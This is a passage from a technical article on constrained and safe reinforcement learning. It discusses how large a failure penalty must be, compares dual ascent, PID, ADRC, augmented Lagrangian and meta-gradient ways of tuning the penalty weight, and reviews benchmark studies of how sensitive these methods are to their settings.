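| 20 | 7.2 | 0.22 | 0.020 |
| 100 | 37,600 | 1.7 | 0.11 |
| 500 | 7.6 × 10²² | 151 | 0.65 |

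Suppose a designer uses γ = 0.99 and C = 0.2. This choice satisfies the bound only if H\* is at most 18. In a worst case, the robot earns 1 per step while it slides toward a failure and 0 per step if it stays put. A 10-step slide has a total score of about −8.5, so staying put is better. A 20-step slide scores about +1.9, so the optimal policy is to fail.

Meeting the bound is sufficient but not necessary. Few tasks give the highest possible reward all the way to a failure and the lowest possible reward for staying safe, so C = 0.2 may well work in a system with an H\* of 20 or even 200, but the designer can't infer this from the bound.

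The reward function affects how far the bound overstates the required penalty. Massiani and colleagues simulated a satellite that fails if it crashes or drifts out of radio range. They tested three reward functions with the same dynamics and discount factor (γ = 0.6). When the only reward was for holding the target orbit, any penalty above zero was enough. When the satellite was rewarded for being at roughly the right distance, whatever its speed, the required penalty rose to 111. With this reward, a satellite can collect points while passing through the right region at high speed on its way to a crash. The third reward function, which discouraged high speeds and the use of the thruster, required a penalty of 136.

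Adding a constant to every reward changes the penalty needed. With γ = 0.99 and H\* = 10, rewards between 1 and 2 need no penalty, because failure means losing at least 1 per step. Rewards between −1 and 0 need a C above 1.1, ten times the value in the table, because failure would otherwise end the negative rewards. Many simulated robot tasks include a constant "alive bonus", and Thomas and colleagues removed it from theirs because it implicitly rewards safety.

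### H\* comes from the dynamics

The designer chooses the rewards and the discount factor but not H\*. In the car example, a doomed car travelling at 20 metres per second hits the pedestrian within the time it would need to stop, which is 2.5 seconds on asphalt and 10 seconds on ice. At ten decisions a second, H\* is about 25 on asphalt and 100 on ice. With γ = 0.99 and rewards between 0 and 1, the bound on C rises from 0.29 on asphalt to 1.7 on ice. A designer who chose C = 0.5 for asphalt would therefore lose the guarantee on ice.

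A faster controller also raises the bound. At 50 decisions a second, the same two stopping times correspond to 125 and 500 steps, and the bound becomes 2.5 on asphalt and 151 on ice. A designer who notices this can offset it by raising γ so that the discounting per second stays the same.

So to be confident that a penalty is large enough, one must know how long the system can keep running before it fails once failure is inevitable. This requires much less knowledge than a full system model does. For the car, the top speed and braking power are enough. Thomas and colleagues treat this time, H\*, as unknown, and in their experiments they chose a planning horizon by hand, hoping it was longer than H\*. Their formula therefore replaces one hand-set number with another, although most engineers would find a stopping time easier to estimate than a penalty.

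Errors in estimating H\* matter more when failures are slow. With γ = 0.99, a designer who assumes H\* is 10 steps when it is really 20 gets about half the required C. One who assumes 250 steps when it is really 500 gets a C of 11 instead of 151.

### Why not choose an enormous penalty?

In theory, any penalty above the threshold works, so a designer who doesn't know H\* could choose a value likely to be large enough, such as a million. But Massiani and colleagues expect the smallest sufficient penalty to work best in practice, because a very large one can lead to poor exploration and a numerically ill-conditioned problem.

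For γ = 0.99 and H\* = 500, the bound of 151 per step is equivalent to a single penalty of about 15,100, while the task's own return can't exceed 100. A critic that predicts this penalty with a 1 per cent error is off by 151, which is more than the difference between doing the task perfectly and not doing it at all. Because a neural network uses the same weights for all states, these errors can spread to nearby safe states.

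A large failure penalty hinders exploration because an untrained policy acts almost at random, and its first attempts to move quickly often end in failure. If the penalty for each failure outweighs all the reward the task could provide, the policy may learn to stand still before it learns that moving earns reward. The simulated four-legged robot of Achiam and colleagues may be an example, since it never learned to earn any reward when the weight on cost was 5.

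In *ROSARL*, Nangue Tasse, Love and colleagues (2023) varied the penalty for touching lava from 0 to 5 in a small grid world. The program has to reach a goal without stepping into the lava, and a random action replaces its chosen one a quarter of the time. Small penalties led to policies that ended up in the lava, and large ones slowed learning. Thomas and colleagues likewise found that a larger C reduced violations but slowed learning of the task.

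*ROSARL* also has a more constructive answer, which is to let the program estimate the penalty. The starting point is a formula for systems with random dynamics and no discounting. There, a policy counts as safe if it makes the probability of failure as small as possible, and according to the formula a penalty is sufficient if it exceeds

$$(R_{\max}-R_{\min})\,\frac{D}{K}$$

D, the *diameter*, is the longest expected time until an episode ends, from any state and under any policy that eventually ends it. K, the *controllability* (C in the paper), measures how much the choice of policy affects the probability of ending safely. It is 1 in a deterministic system and approaches 0 as chance, rather than the policy, determines the outcome. The crossing robot's threshold of 0.6/p has much the same structure, since it divides a difference in reward by a difference in the probability of failure.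 If a safer action reduces the risk only slightly, the penalty has to be large to make that action worthwhile.

D and K both depend on the dynamics, and Nangue Tasse and colleagues acknowledge that both are difficult to estimate from experience. Their algorithm therefore tracks the lowest and highest values the critic has predicted so far and sets the penalty to the difference between them, or to the largest negative reward if that is greater. This requires no model. In the grid world, the estimated penalty grew as the actions became less reliable, as expected from the formula.

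They also tested the method on a navigation task from OpenAI's Safety Gym, modified so that any collision ended the episode. They added the estimated penalty to trust region policy optimisation (TRPO), the predecessor of PPO, and averaged the results of ten runs. The agent collided far less often than agents trained with plain TRPO, TRPO with a Lagrange multiplier or CPO, even though the last two methods had a cost limit of 0. However, it also had a lower return.

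The substitute sets K to 1, which is correct only for deterministic systems. In other systems, the program has to rely on the estimate growing with each accidental failure. The method also covers only failures that end the episode. Nangue Tasse and colleagues claim that any penalty below their formula makes the optimal policy unsafe, which can't be true in general. The satellite needed hardly any penalty under one of its reward functions, and a smaller penalty is enough in some cases of their own four-state example.

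### Where the assumptions fail

The assumption of a maximum time to failure, T_f, does not hold in a standard model of a walking robot, which treats the body as an inverted pendulum that the feet have to catch. From a state just outside the viability kernel, the pendulum tips over very slowly at first. If it is one metre long, every tenfold reduction in the distance to the edge of the kernel delays the fall by about another 0.7 seconds, without limit. The model therefore has no finite T_f, and the formula gives no finite penalty. Massiani and colleagues argue that real robots and people don't take forever to fall, so the flaw lies in the model and a finite T_f is a reasonable assumption. They may be right, but an engineer would then have to measure T_f on the real machine.

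Random dynamics are harder to handle. Thomas and colleagues sketch an extension in which an action counts as irrecoverable if the probability of eventual failure is at least p, however well the policy acts afterwards. They assume that such an action leads to failure within H steps with probability at least q. One of the conditions they derive for C can hold only if qγ^H is greater than p, but they also note that q can't be greater than p, so no penalty satisfies the condition as it stands. The difficulty goes beyond the algebra, because an action whose failure probability is slightly above p is almost as risky as one slightly below it, and a small difference in reward can outweigh the difference in penalties.

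Algorithms that reward randomness raise another problem. Soft actor-critic, a popular model-free method, adds a bonus for varied behaviour, and the *temperature*, α, sets the size of this bonus. The optimal policy under this objective gives every action some probability, including those that lead out of the viability kernel. *Viability of Future Actions* (Massiani, von Rohr and colleagues, 2025) shows that no finite penalty then reproduces the constrained solution exactly, but a large enough penalty makes the probability of each action that leads out of the kernel as small as desired. If the finished controller always takes the most probable action instead of choosing at random, it is safe once the penalty exceeds a finite threshold.

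The designer also has to choose the penalty and the temperature α together, because a higher temperature requires a larger penalty. If two actions' long-term scores differ by Δ, the worse one has probability 1/(1 + e^{Δ/α}). To keep this below one in a million, Δ has to be at least 13.8 times the temperature, so doubling the temperature doubles the required difference. In the paper's grid-world experiments, any fixed penalty became too small once the temperature was high enough. But when the penalty was sufficient, a higher temperature kept the policies farther from dangerous states and helped them cope with disturbances to their actions.

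Finally, the theorem applies to exactly optimal controllers, but in practice the policy and the critic are neural networks. The proof treats the values inside and outside the kernel as independent, but in a network, changing one affects the other. Massiani and colleagues say it is an open question whether a finite penalty still guarantees safety in that case.

### When some failures are allowed

The theorem applies only if the designer wants no failures. *Safe Value Functions* includes a two-state example in which some risk of failure is allowed. The system starts in a safe state, where one action keeps it there with no reward and the other gives a reward of 1 but leads to a failure with a cost of 1. The discount factor is 0.1, and the limit on expected discounted cost is 0.01.

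The example counts this choice once, and the controller takes the risky action with probability θ. The reward and the cost are both discounted by one step, so each has an expected value of 0.1θ. The best policy within the limit is therefore θ = 0.1. The penalty comes one step later still, which gives the penalised problem the score

$$0.1\,\theta\,(1 - 0.1\,p)$$

If p is below 10, the score is highest at θ = 1, and the optimal policy always fails. If p is above 10, the optimal policy never takes the risk and earns nothing. At p\* = 10 the score is zero for every θ, so every policy is optimal, including both the correct one and the one that always fails, which has ten times the permitted cost. The crossing robot had the same kind of tie at a weight of 6.

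The limit doesn't appear in the penalised score. If the designer raised the limit from 0.01 to 0.05, the best policy would take the risky action half the time, but p\* would still be 10.

This is because the best policy under a limit above zero generally has to randomise, while an unconstrained problem always has a deterministic optimal policy. In the penalised problem, randomising can be optimal only between tied actions, and then the right mixture scores no higher than any other. CMDP theory guarantees that, at the right penalty, at least one of the tied policies solves the constrained problem, but not that a learning algorithm will find it. The difficulty disappears when the limit is zero, because the task is then an ordinary RL problem inside the viability kernel.

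Designers can't always choose a limit of zero. On a floor where even the slowest crossing sometimes ends in a fall, no policy is free of failures, so the theorem doesn't apply. Massiani and colleagues recommend a limit on risk for such systems, but a fixed penalty can't reliably enforce one.

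## Can the penalty weight tune itself?

A fixed weight on falls has to match the floor, and the engineer doesn't know the floor. But the program measures the cost of its current policy at every iteration anyway, and it can use that measurement to correct the weight. The usual version of PPO-Lagrangian does so with a rule called *dual ascent*:

$$\lambda_{k+1} = \max\big(0,\;\lambda_k + \eta\,(\hat J_C(\pi_k) - d)\big)$$

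Here Ĵ_C is the measured cost of the policy, d is the cost limit and η is a step size. The weight increases when the cost is above the limit and decreases when it is below. It cannot go below zero, because a negative weight would reward the policy for incurring cost.

### The crossing robot under dual ascent

Suppose η = 50, the weight starts at 0, and the program measures costs exactly and finds the best policy for each weight. At first the robot crosses fast every time, at a cost of 0.1. That is 0.05 over the limit, so each update raises the weight by 2.5 until it reaches 7.5, which is past the tie at 6. The best policy is now to always cross slowly, so the cost drops to 0 and the weight falls back to 5. The robot then crosses fast again, and from then on the weight alternates between 5 and 7.5.

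These alternating policies have an average cost of 0.05 and an average return of 0.7, which match the best policy's values exactly, but the program never finds the half-and-half mixture. If the engineer stops training and installs the latest policy, the robot either breaks the limit or is needlessly slow. Keeping both networks and picking one at random before each crossing would work, but most projects keep only the last network.

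A smaller step size doesn't fix this. With η = 1, the weight moves by 0.05 at a time and needs about 120 updates to reach 6, and the robot falls too often throughout. After that, the weight stays within 0.05 of 6, but the policy can still jump between always fast and always slow. Starting the weight at 10 would avoid the early falls, since the robot would go slowly until the weight dropped below 6. SafePO's default starting value is 0.001, so the weight approaches 6 from below, where the robot falls too often.

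Real measurements are also noisy. If the robot makes 20 fast crossings per update, the measured cost has a standard deviation of 0.067, which is larger than the 0.05 excess being measured. About one batch in eight has no falls, so the weight drops when it should rise.

Still, dual ascent can adapt when the floor changes, which the fixed weight could not do. As long as training continues, the rule moves the weight toward the new tie without anyone measuring the floor.

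### What the theory promises

For each weight, let D(λ) be the highest score any policy can reach:

$$D(\lambda) = \max_\pi\,\big[J_R(\pi) - \lambda\,(J_C(\pi) - d)\big]$$

A policy that respects the limit scores at least its own return, since the bracketed penalty is zero or negative. So every D(λ) is an upper bound on the return of the best safe policy. For the crossing robot, D falls from 1 at λ = 0 to 0.7 at λ = 6 and then rises again. The lowest bound, 0.7, equals the best constrained return, so there is no *duality gap*. The slope of D is d − J_C, which means that dual ascent walks downhill on this curve. (Textbooks that minimise instead of maximise have the opposite signs, hence "ascent".)

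Paternain and colleagues proved in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* (2019) that the gap is zero for CMDPs in general, which is surprising because the expected return is not a convex function of the policy. The proof requires bounded rewards and costs, at least one policy whose cost is strictly below the limit, and a set of policies that includes random ones. If the robot had to pick one speed and keep it, the best safe return would be 0.4 while the lowest value of D stayed at 0.7. A neural network can't represent every policy, but the gap shrinks as the network's approximation improves.

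A limit of zero fails the second condition, because no cost can be below it. The excess is also never negative, so the update rule can never lower the weight. With η = 50, the crossing robot's weight would rise to 5, then 10, and stay there. That weight is right for this robot, but a program that starts with a poor policy may end up with a far larger weight than it needs and keep it.

The other part of the theory concerns how fast the penalty weight changes relative to the policy. In Vivek Borkar's 2005 convergence proof, the step sizes for both shrink over time, but the weight's shrink faster. The weight is then almost constant while the policy learns, and the policy stays almost optimal for the current weight. With steps of 1/k^0.6 for the policy and 1/k for the weight, for example, the weight's step is about a fortieth of the policy's after 10,000 updates. PPO-Lagrangian imitates this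 by updating the weight once per iteration while the policy takes many gradient steps, but clipping limits how far those steps can move the policy, and the weight's speed relative to the policy's doesn't keep falling.

Even with perfect separation, the theory gives only the right penalty weight, which doesn't by itself determine the right policy, as the two-state example showed. The crossing robot's policy was optimal for every weight, but it still alternated.

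### Adding friction

If the policy changes gradually, it swings instead of jumping. Let x be the share of fast crossings, p the probability that one ends in a fall, and a the speed at which the policy follows its gradient. Ignoring noise and the bounds on x and λ,

$$\dot x = a\,(0.6 - p\lambda), \qquad \dot\lambda = \eta\,(p x - d)$$

and combining the two gives

$$\ddot x = -\,a\,\eta\,p^2\,\Big(x - \frac{d}{p}\Big)$$

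This is the equation of a mass on a frictionless spring, which oscillates forever. The oscillation comes from delay. λ keeps rising while the robot goes fast too often, so it peaks just as x reaches the right value. The high penalty weight then pushes x past that value.

A control engineer would recognise dual ascent as *integral control*, in which the correction is the accumulated sum of past errors. The standard remedy is a PID controller, which adds a *proportional* term for the present error and a *derivative* term for its rate of change. Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, applied it to the multiplier:

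$$\lambda_k = \max\Big(0,\; K_P\,e_k + K_I\sum_{j\le k} e_j + K_D\,(e_k - e_{k-1})\Big), \qquad e_k = \hat J_C(\pi_k) - d$$

In the spring equation, the proportional term adds friction of strength a p² K_P. The smallest gain that prevents overshoot is

$$K_P = \frac{2}{p}\sqrt{\frac{K_I}{a}}$$

So the required gain still depends on the dynamics, through p. A gain just large enough to stop the swings on a floor where p = 0.2 is half the gain needed where p = 0.1. The formula also contains a, which depends on the policy's own learning rate.

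The numerical scale of the cost also matters. If the designer assigns a cost of 10 to a fall instead of 1 and raises the limit to match, the errors grow tenfold while the right weight shrinks tenfold, so every gain has to be 100 times smaller. Stooke and colleagues rescaled the gradients so that the relative scales of reward and cost no longer affect the controller. They reported the best results to date on OpenAI's Safety Gym and greater robustness to the settings.

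Later results are less favourable to PID control. *Saute RL* (2022), which proposes a rival method, compared it with plain dual ascent, both on top of TRPO, and found no significant difference "even after significant tuning efforts". On a task where a simulated car drives to a goal, the mean safety cost during training was 13.7 with PID and 16.7 without, against 19.9 for an algorithm that ignored safety. In the worst one per cent of episodes, the safety cost was at least 83 with PID and 64 without. Baselines from a paper proposing a rival method deserve some suspicion, but the next paper, which builds on PID control, also found mixed results for it.

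### Estimating the disturbance

*Active disturbance rejection control* (ADRC) comes from industrial control, where engineers use it on machines they can't model well. It lumps everything unknown into a single disturbance, estimates that disturbance from measurements, and subtracts it. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) treats the policy's cost as the hard-to-model system, with λ as the control input.

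The method changes the PID rule in two ways. First, the controller follows a target that starts at the policy's current cost and falls to the cost limit at a speed c_r, which avoids a sharp correction early in training. Second, an observer estimates the disturbance from recent changes in the cost. The program calculates a lower bound for the observer's gain during training, so the designer doesn't have to choose it. Two other gains remain, k_ap and k_ad, which act on the tracking error and its rate of change.

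The experiments covered twelve tasks (three simulated robots, four tasks each) with five seeds and a cost limit of 25. For four of these tasks, the table gives the percentage of PPO training episodes that exceeded this limit.

| Task | Dual ascent | PID | ADRC |
|---|---|---|---|
| CarButton | 89.8 | 85.1 | 50.2 |
| CarCircle | 46.7 | 52.8 | 21.4 |
| RacecarGoal | 80.9 | 72.3 | 47.1 |
| RacecarPush | 57.9 | 70.8 | 47.3 |

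With PPO, ADRC had the lowest violation rate on all twelve tasks, while PID was worse than plain dual ascent on three. With DDPG, an algorithm that also learns from old data, ADRC had the lowest rate on only six. Some of its advantage comes from staying well below the limit. On a speed-limited hopping robot trained with TRPO, the average cost was 12.0 with ADRC and 24.4 with PID, but the reward was a quarter lower with ADRC. The paper's tables also disagree in places. The same two violation rates are listed for dual ascent and PID, respectively, on CarPush in one table, and for PID and dual ascent on CarGoal in another.

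Each of the three new settings was tested separately. On CarPush with PPO, k_ad hardly mattered, with violation rates of 15 or 16 per cent for all values from 0.01 to 1. For k_ap, the rate was 43 per cent at 0.01, 16 at 0.1 and 86 at 1, which is worse than both PID (67) and dual ascent (46). Raising c_r from 0.05 to 0.25 in equal steps gave rates of 45, 16, 57, 12 and 34 per cent. No sensible mechanism would produce this pattern, so much of the variation is probably luck. The default settings gave a rate of 16 per cent in this test but averaged 42 per cent over five seeds in the main experiment.

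The accompanying theory describes a simplified model of how cost responds to λ, not neural network training. In that model, the default gains (k_ap = 0.1 and k_ad = 0.01) don't look well chosen, because even a perfect estimate of the disturbance would leave an oscillation that repeats about every 20 updates and takes about 140 updates to halve in amplitude. If training is smoother than that in practice, the model doesn't explain why.

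### A penalty that acts at once

The *augmented Lagrangian*, an old method from constrained optimisation, adds a second penalty that grows with the square of the violation. For the crossing robot the score becomes, roughly,

$$J_R - \lambda\,(J_C - d) - \frac{\rho}{2}\,(J_C - d)^2$$

with the squared term switched off when the cost is far enough below the limit. After each round, λ rises by ρ times the excess, so ρ also serves as the step size.

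With ρ = 50 and a starting weight of 0, the weight goes to 2.5 and 5 as before. But at λ = 5 the best policy now goes fast only 70 per cent of the time, because beyond that share the squared penalty outweighs the extra reward. The cost is 0.07, so the weight rises by 1 to 6. The best policy is then the half-and-half mixture, where it stays. The squared term breaks the tie that made every mixture equally good under the plain weight. This idealised calculation assumes exact measurements, and squaring a noisy estimate of the cost adds further error.

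Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning*, apply this method to a harder problem: keeping the system safe from every starting state, not just on average. A single weight penalizes risk equally in all states, which they argue makes a policy too cautious in safe states and not cautious enough in dangerous ones. They replace λ with a network that outputs a weight for each state.

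Dual ascent oscillates more in such a network than with a single number. Raising the weight at a cliff edge also raises it for similar states nearby that are safe. And once the policy stops visiting a dangerous state, later updates can erase the weight the network had learned for it. Zhang, Yang and colleagues therefore don't apply gradient steps to the network directly. They compute a target for each state,

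$$\lambda_{\text{target}}(x) = \max\big(\lambda(x) + \rho\,F(x),\; 0\big)$$

and train the network to reproduce it by ordinary regression. F(x) measures future violations from state x and must be zero or less for the state to count as safe. They report better safety and higher returns than earlier methods, along with steadier training. Their proof that the weights converge concerns the multiplier function itself, and a network only approximates that function.

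If F is the discounted number of future violations, as in the paper's own example, it can't be negative, so the target never falls, just as a single weight never falls under a cost limit of zero. Other versions of F take negative values in safe states, so the weight can fall again.

### Solving for the weight instead of stepping

Yu, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Structural Dual Adaptation for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, remove the step size altogether. For a fixed policy with cost c, the exact solution of the multiplier's own problem is crude: zero if c is below the limit, and the largest permitted value if c is above it. They add terms that smooth this switch, and the new weight then satisfies

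$$\lambda = \beta\,\big(c + m(\lambda) - d\big)$$

unless it hits zero or the cap. Here m is a second average of the cost over the same episodes, with more weight on those that score well after the penalty. A *temperature* τ controls how strongly m favours these episodes. The program finds λ by a simple search that narrows the range from 0 to 10 down to about 0.02 in 15 rounds.

If all episodes cost about the same, m is close to c and the penalty starts when the cost reaches half the limit. This built-in safety margin shows in the results. On five speed-limited robots with a limit of 25, the final average costs with PPO were between 14 and 21. For a four-legged robot called Ant, the cost exceeded the limit in 6.7 per cent of updates during training, compared with 38.7 per cent under plain dual ascent, and the final reward was almost the same. The weight moved more than ten times as much per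 update, so large changes in the weight aren't harmful in themselves, provided they happen at the right time.

Yu and colleagues also tested 18 settings of HASARD, a benchmark in which the policy sees only first-person images. Only their method met the cost limit in all 18, though the comparison used archived runs of the other methods. In one setting it earned a reward of 19.5, twice the 9.7 of plain PPO, which has no cost limit to meet. No choice of penalty weight can earn more reward than an ideal optimiser with no penalty, so the gain must have come from something else, perhaps better exploration or a difference in implementation.

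On Ant, the reward stayed between 3,086 and 3,200 and the cost always met the limit when β was varied from 0.1 to 5 and when its term was removed. Temperatures from 1 to 2 made similarly little difference. This is the best evidence of robustness in any of these papers, but it comes from a single task.

The crossing robot shows how the default could fail. When a fall costs 1, c and m can't exceed 1, so with β = 0.1 the weight stays below 0.2 whatever the robot does, but it would need to be 6. Like η and the PID gains, β has units of reward per squared cost, so a value that suits costs in the tens is too small for costs below 1. According to the paper's theory, the method reaches the exact optimum only if β equals the optimal weight divided by m at the optimum. For the crossing robot with τ = 1, that is about 35,000, and calculating it requires already knowing the optimum.

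### Learning the settings by gradient

Another approach is to learn the settings themselves. A *meta-gradient* method makes an ordinary update to the policy, scores the result, and uses differentiation to work out how a slightly different setting would have changed that score, then adjusts the setting accordingly. *Meta SAC-Lag* (Honari and colleagues, 2024) applies this to soft actor-critic with a Lagrange multiplier, adjusting the safety threshold and other safety-related settings. Its tests included a real robot arm that learned to pour coffee without spilling.

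Tuning the threshold differs from tuning the weight because the threshold is part of the task. A program that changes the threshold is no longer solving the problem the warehouse manager stated, unless the score it uses to judge the result measures the same goal in another way. Someone has to write that score and choose the step size for the meta-gradient.

### Which choices remain

| Method | No longer set by hand | Set by hand instead |
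|---|---|---|
| Dual ascent | The weight | Starting weight, η |
| PID control | η | Three gains; in common code also a delay, two smoothing factors and a cap |
| Disturbance rejection | The PID gains | k_ap, k_ad and c_r, plus the same delay, smoothing and cap |
| Augmented Lagrangian with a multiplier network | A separate η | ρ or a rule for adjusting it; the network and its training |
| Regularised objective | η | β, τ and a cap |
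| Meta-gradient | Safety threshold and related settings | The score for judging updates, and its step size |

None of these methods has fewer settings to tune than a fixed weight, but some of them tolerate a badly chosen setting better. With a fixed weight of 5, the crossing robot keeps falling at twice the limit however long it trains. With dual ascent, any η from 5 to 500 eventually brings the average cost to 0.05, because the rule keeps accumulating the error until it averages zero. A bad η makes the approach slow or the swings wide, but it doesn't change the final average cost. PID control keeps this property through its integral term, and the augmented Lagrangian also keeps it. The regularised objective lacks it because its weight depends only on the latest batch, so a badly scaled β can leave the policy permanently over the limit.

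For a policy trained in simulation, dual ascent replaces a penalty weight that has to be nearly exact with a setting that can be off by a large factor. On a physical robot, the swings and the slow approach cause real falls. The settings that control them depend on how often the robot falls and how fast the policy learns, so choosing them still takes trial runs or some knowledge of the floor.

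## How much do the results depend on the settings?

In theory, dual ascent tolerates a badly chosen step size, but only experiments can settle whether it does so within an ordinary training run. The most thorough so far are by Spoor and colleagues, who revised their study in March 2026. They measured what a wide range of fixed weights can achieve, then compared two automatic rules with the best fixed weight.

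### Twenty-five weights on eight tasks

All eight tasks are simulated and come from the Safety-Gymnasium benchmark. In four navigation tasks, a robot called Point drives on a flat surface while avoiding certain areas or objects. Depending on the task, it has to circle, reach a goal, press buttons or push an object. In the other four, a robot (Hopper, Walker2d, HalfCheetah or Ant) has to run forward as fast as possible without breaking a speed limit.

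For each task, Spoor and colleagues trained PPO with 25 fixed values of λ between 0.1 and 10, each about 21 per cent larger than the last. They repeated every value with ten seeds, the numbers that determine all the random choices in a training run. The 2,480 runs, including those with the automatic rules, took about 57,000 core-hours, or 148 days on a 16-core computer.

*Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) warns that an algorithm can look highly sensitive to a setting only because the experimenters tested too few values, and that the best value can fall outside a badly chosen range.

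The right weight, λ, varied a good deal between tasks, even though the study rescales the gradients to make it comparable. With the same robot and a cost limit of 25, it was 0.73 for pushing an object and 4.33 for pressing buttons. Tightening the limit to 10 tripled the weight for pushing, to 2.24. For Hopper with a limit of 400, the weight was 0.07, just outside the range of the sweep.

### Return-cost frontiers

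The policies trained with each weight have an average return and an average cost, which give one point on a graph of return against cost. The upper edge of these points is the *return-cost frontier*, or Pareto frontier. A policy is on the frontier if no other policy has both a higher return and a lower cost.

The crossing robot's frontier is a straight line from a cost of 0 and a return of 0.4 (always slow) to a cost of 0.1 and a return of 1 (always fast). Its slope is 0.6/0.1 = 6, so each extra unit of permitted cost adds 6 units of return. This is also the weight at which the two speeds tied. In general, the weight that solves a constrained problem is the slope of the frontier at the cost limit, though the values of λ in this study are not slopes because of the rescaling.

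A steep slope means that the limit is restrictive, since a slightly tighter one would sacrifice a lot of return. Where the frontier is flat, tightening the limit costs little. Spoor and colleagues found quite different shapes:

- For circling, the frontier is steep below a cost of about 20 and nearly flat above it.
- For pressing buttons, the slope is about the same everywhere.
- For Hopper, the frontier is steep up to a cost of about 25, flatter up to about 300, and then steep again.

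The same cost limit can therefore be hard to meet on one task and almost irrelevant on another. The study recommends testing each task at two or three limits chosen from its frontier, such as 15 and 40 for reaching a goal or 5 and 400 for Ant. SafePO and many papers use a default of 25, which is not one of the recommended limits.

These frontiers show only what PPO learned, and a better algorithm might find policies above them. A small test with soft actor-critic on the circling task, using five seeds, produced a different and less favourable curve. Slopes are also hard to compare between groups of tasks because they depend on the scale of the rewards. Multiplying every reward by 100 would make any frontier 100 times steeper. Spoor and colleagues call the speed-limit tasks more restrictive because their frontiers are steeper, but returns on those tasks are in the thousands, compared with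 tens for navigation.

### No rule wins everywhere

The table shows the average cost over the last 5 per cent of training on the navigation tasks, with the standard deviation over ten seeds. The fixed weight is the one that should meet the limit, based on the sweep.

| Task | Limit | Fixed λ | Cost, fixed λ | Cost, dual ascent | Cost, PID |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circle | 10 | 1.07 | 3.9 ± 2.6 | 9.6 ± 2.4 | 4.1 ± 4.0 |
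| Circle | 25 | 0.80 | 4.8 ± 3.9 | 19.9 ± 7.7 | 23.4 ± 6.6 |
| Goal | 10 | 4.67 | 8.5 ± 4.8 | 9.1 ± 2.5 | 27.5 ± 2.1 |
| Goal | 25 | 2.31 | 25.5 ± 1.8 | 25.5 ± 0.6 | 30.8 ± 2.0 |
| Button | 10 | 7.95 | 11.4 ± 2.1 | 7.8 ± 1.5 | 15.6 ± 4.3 |
| Button | 25 | 4.33 | 14.1 ± 4.9 | 26.7 ± 2.3 | 24.9 ± 8.4 |
| Push | 10 | 2.24 | 11.9 ± 2.4 | 8.9 ± 3.7 | 10.7 ± 2.3 |
| Push | 25 | 0.73 | 28.1 ± 5.9 | 25.4 ± 2.4 | 20.4 ± 3.3 |

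On the goal task with a cost limit of 10, PID control ended at a cost of 27.5 and dual ascent at 9.1. PID control also earned more than three times the return (22.3 against 6.6), so choosing by return alone would have selected the policies that broke the limit. With a limit of 25, no method's average cost met the limit on this task, although the fixed weight and dual ascent exceeded it by only about half a unit.

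Over all eight tasks and both limits, dual ascent met the limit on average in 12 of 16 cases, and PID and the fixed weight each did so in 9. Among the methods that met the limit, dual ascent had the highest return in 7 cases, PID in 6 and the fixed weight in 2. The method with the highest return often changed when only the limit changed. For pushing, for example, it was dual ascent at a limit of 10 and PID at 25.

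The poor result for the fixed weight is surprising, since Spoor and colleagues chose each weight after 250 training runs on the task. For circling with a limit of 25, the chosen weight gave a cost of only 4.8. They attribute this to the smoothing they applied to the curves, and they may be right. But if 250 runs don't locate the weight reliably, an engineer who can do only ten is very unlikely to find it.

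The study tested only one PID configuration, with proportional and integral gains of 0.0001 and no derivative term, and those gains may explain its worst miss. If the cost exceeded the limit by 17.5 at every one of the 1,750 training iterations, an integral gain of 0.0001 would raise λ by only about 3 over the whole run. Dual ascent, with its step size of 0.035, would raise λ by the same amount in five iterations. Since λ started at 1, the PID controller would bring it to only about 4, below the fixed weight of 4.67 for this limit, so training may have ended before λ rose far enough. Larger gains might have reversed the result, so the study compares particular settings more than it compares the two update rules.

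Older rankings of algorithms are no more stable. In the 2019 Safety Gym experiments, CPO exceeded its cost limits far more than PPO-Lagrangian did. But a case study in the documentation for OmniSafe, the software library that Spoor and colleagues used, says that both algorithms optimize for high rewards with large swings in cost, and that the swings are worse for PPO-Lagrangian. The case study attributes the swings to the difficulty of choosing the initial weight and its learning rate, and reports that PID control markedly reduces the extremes.

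Tetteh and Fleming (2026), in *Seeing Before Colliding*, trained CPO and PPO-Lagrangian to drive a simulated racing car. On the hardest track, with a cost limit of 25, the cost averaged 36 for CPO (standard deviation 16) and 56 for PPO-Lagrangian (standard deviation 36). This reverses the 2019 order, but each algorithm was run with only three seeds, and another three could easily reverse it again.

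### What the averages hide

When dual ascent met the limit of 10 on the goal task, its average cost was 9.06 with a standard deviation of 2.46. If costs follow a bell curve, about a third of the policies trained this way exceed the limit. This is a serious risk because an engineer installs only one policy.

The result for HalfCheetah with a limit of 400 is more extreme. The fixed weight had the highest return of the methods that met the limit, and its average cost was only 284. But the standard deviation was 428, which is too large for ten costs that are all between 0 and 400. At least one of the ten runs must have had a cost above 850, more than twice the limit.

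Tetteh and Fleming report compliance for each seed, which few studies do. Their method raises λ when an image-recognition model detects a likely crash. Over five seeds, its average cost was 22.5, below the limit of 25, but one seed exceeded the limit. In a separate comparison with three seeds, the average was 30.5, although only one seed exceeded the limit. The average can therefore be above or below the limit when most of the policies comply.

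One response, raised by Spoor and colleagues, is to train with a stricter limit than the real one. If the spread stayed the same, the average cost on the goal task would have to be about 6 for about 95 per cent of policies to fall below a cost of 10. Along the frontier for this task, between costs of 9 and 25, each unit cut from the cost lowers the return by about one unit. If that continues below 9, reducing the average to 6 would remove nearly half of the 6.6 units of return that dual ascent earned.

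The figures also average over the last 5 per cent of a run, which covers about 87 iterations, and the policy changes at each one. The crossing robot's alternating policies would match the limit exactly on such a measure, so it makes dual ascent look better than it is. The plots in OmniSafe's case study leave out data points more than three standard deviations from the mean. In a study of safety, this common practice can remove the episodes that matter most.

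In simulation, an engineer can get around much of this by training ten policies, testing each one and keeping the best that complies. The chosen policy then needs a new test, because the best of ten noisy results is partly luck. Showing that the training procedure is reliable takes far more work. The engineer would have to test 59 policies, and find that all of them comply, to say with 95 per cent confidence that at least 95 per cent of policies trained this way would comply.

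### Sensitivity without a safety constraint

Some of this variability has nothing to do with safety, since ordinary RL is sensitive to its settings too. Adkins, Bowling and White (2024), in *A Method for Evaluating Hyperparameter Sensitivity in Reinforcement Learning*, proposed a way to measure it. They first rescale the scores on each task so that the 5th percentile of all results becomes 0 and the 95th becomes 1. The sensitivity of an algorithm ω is then

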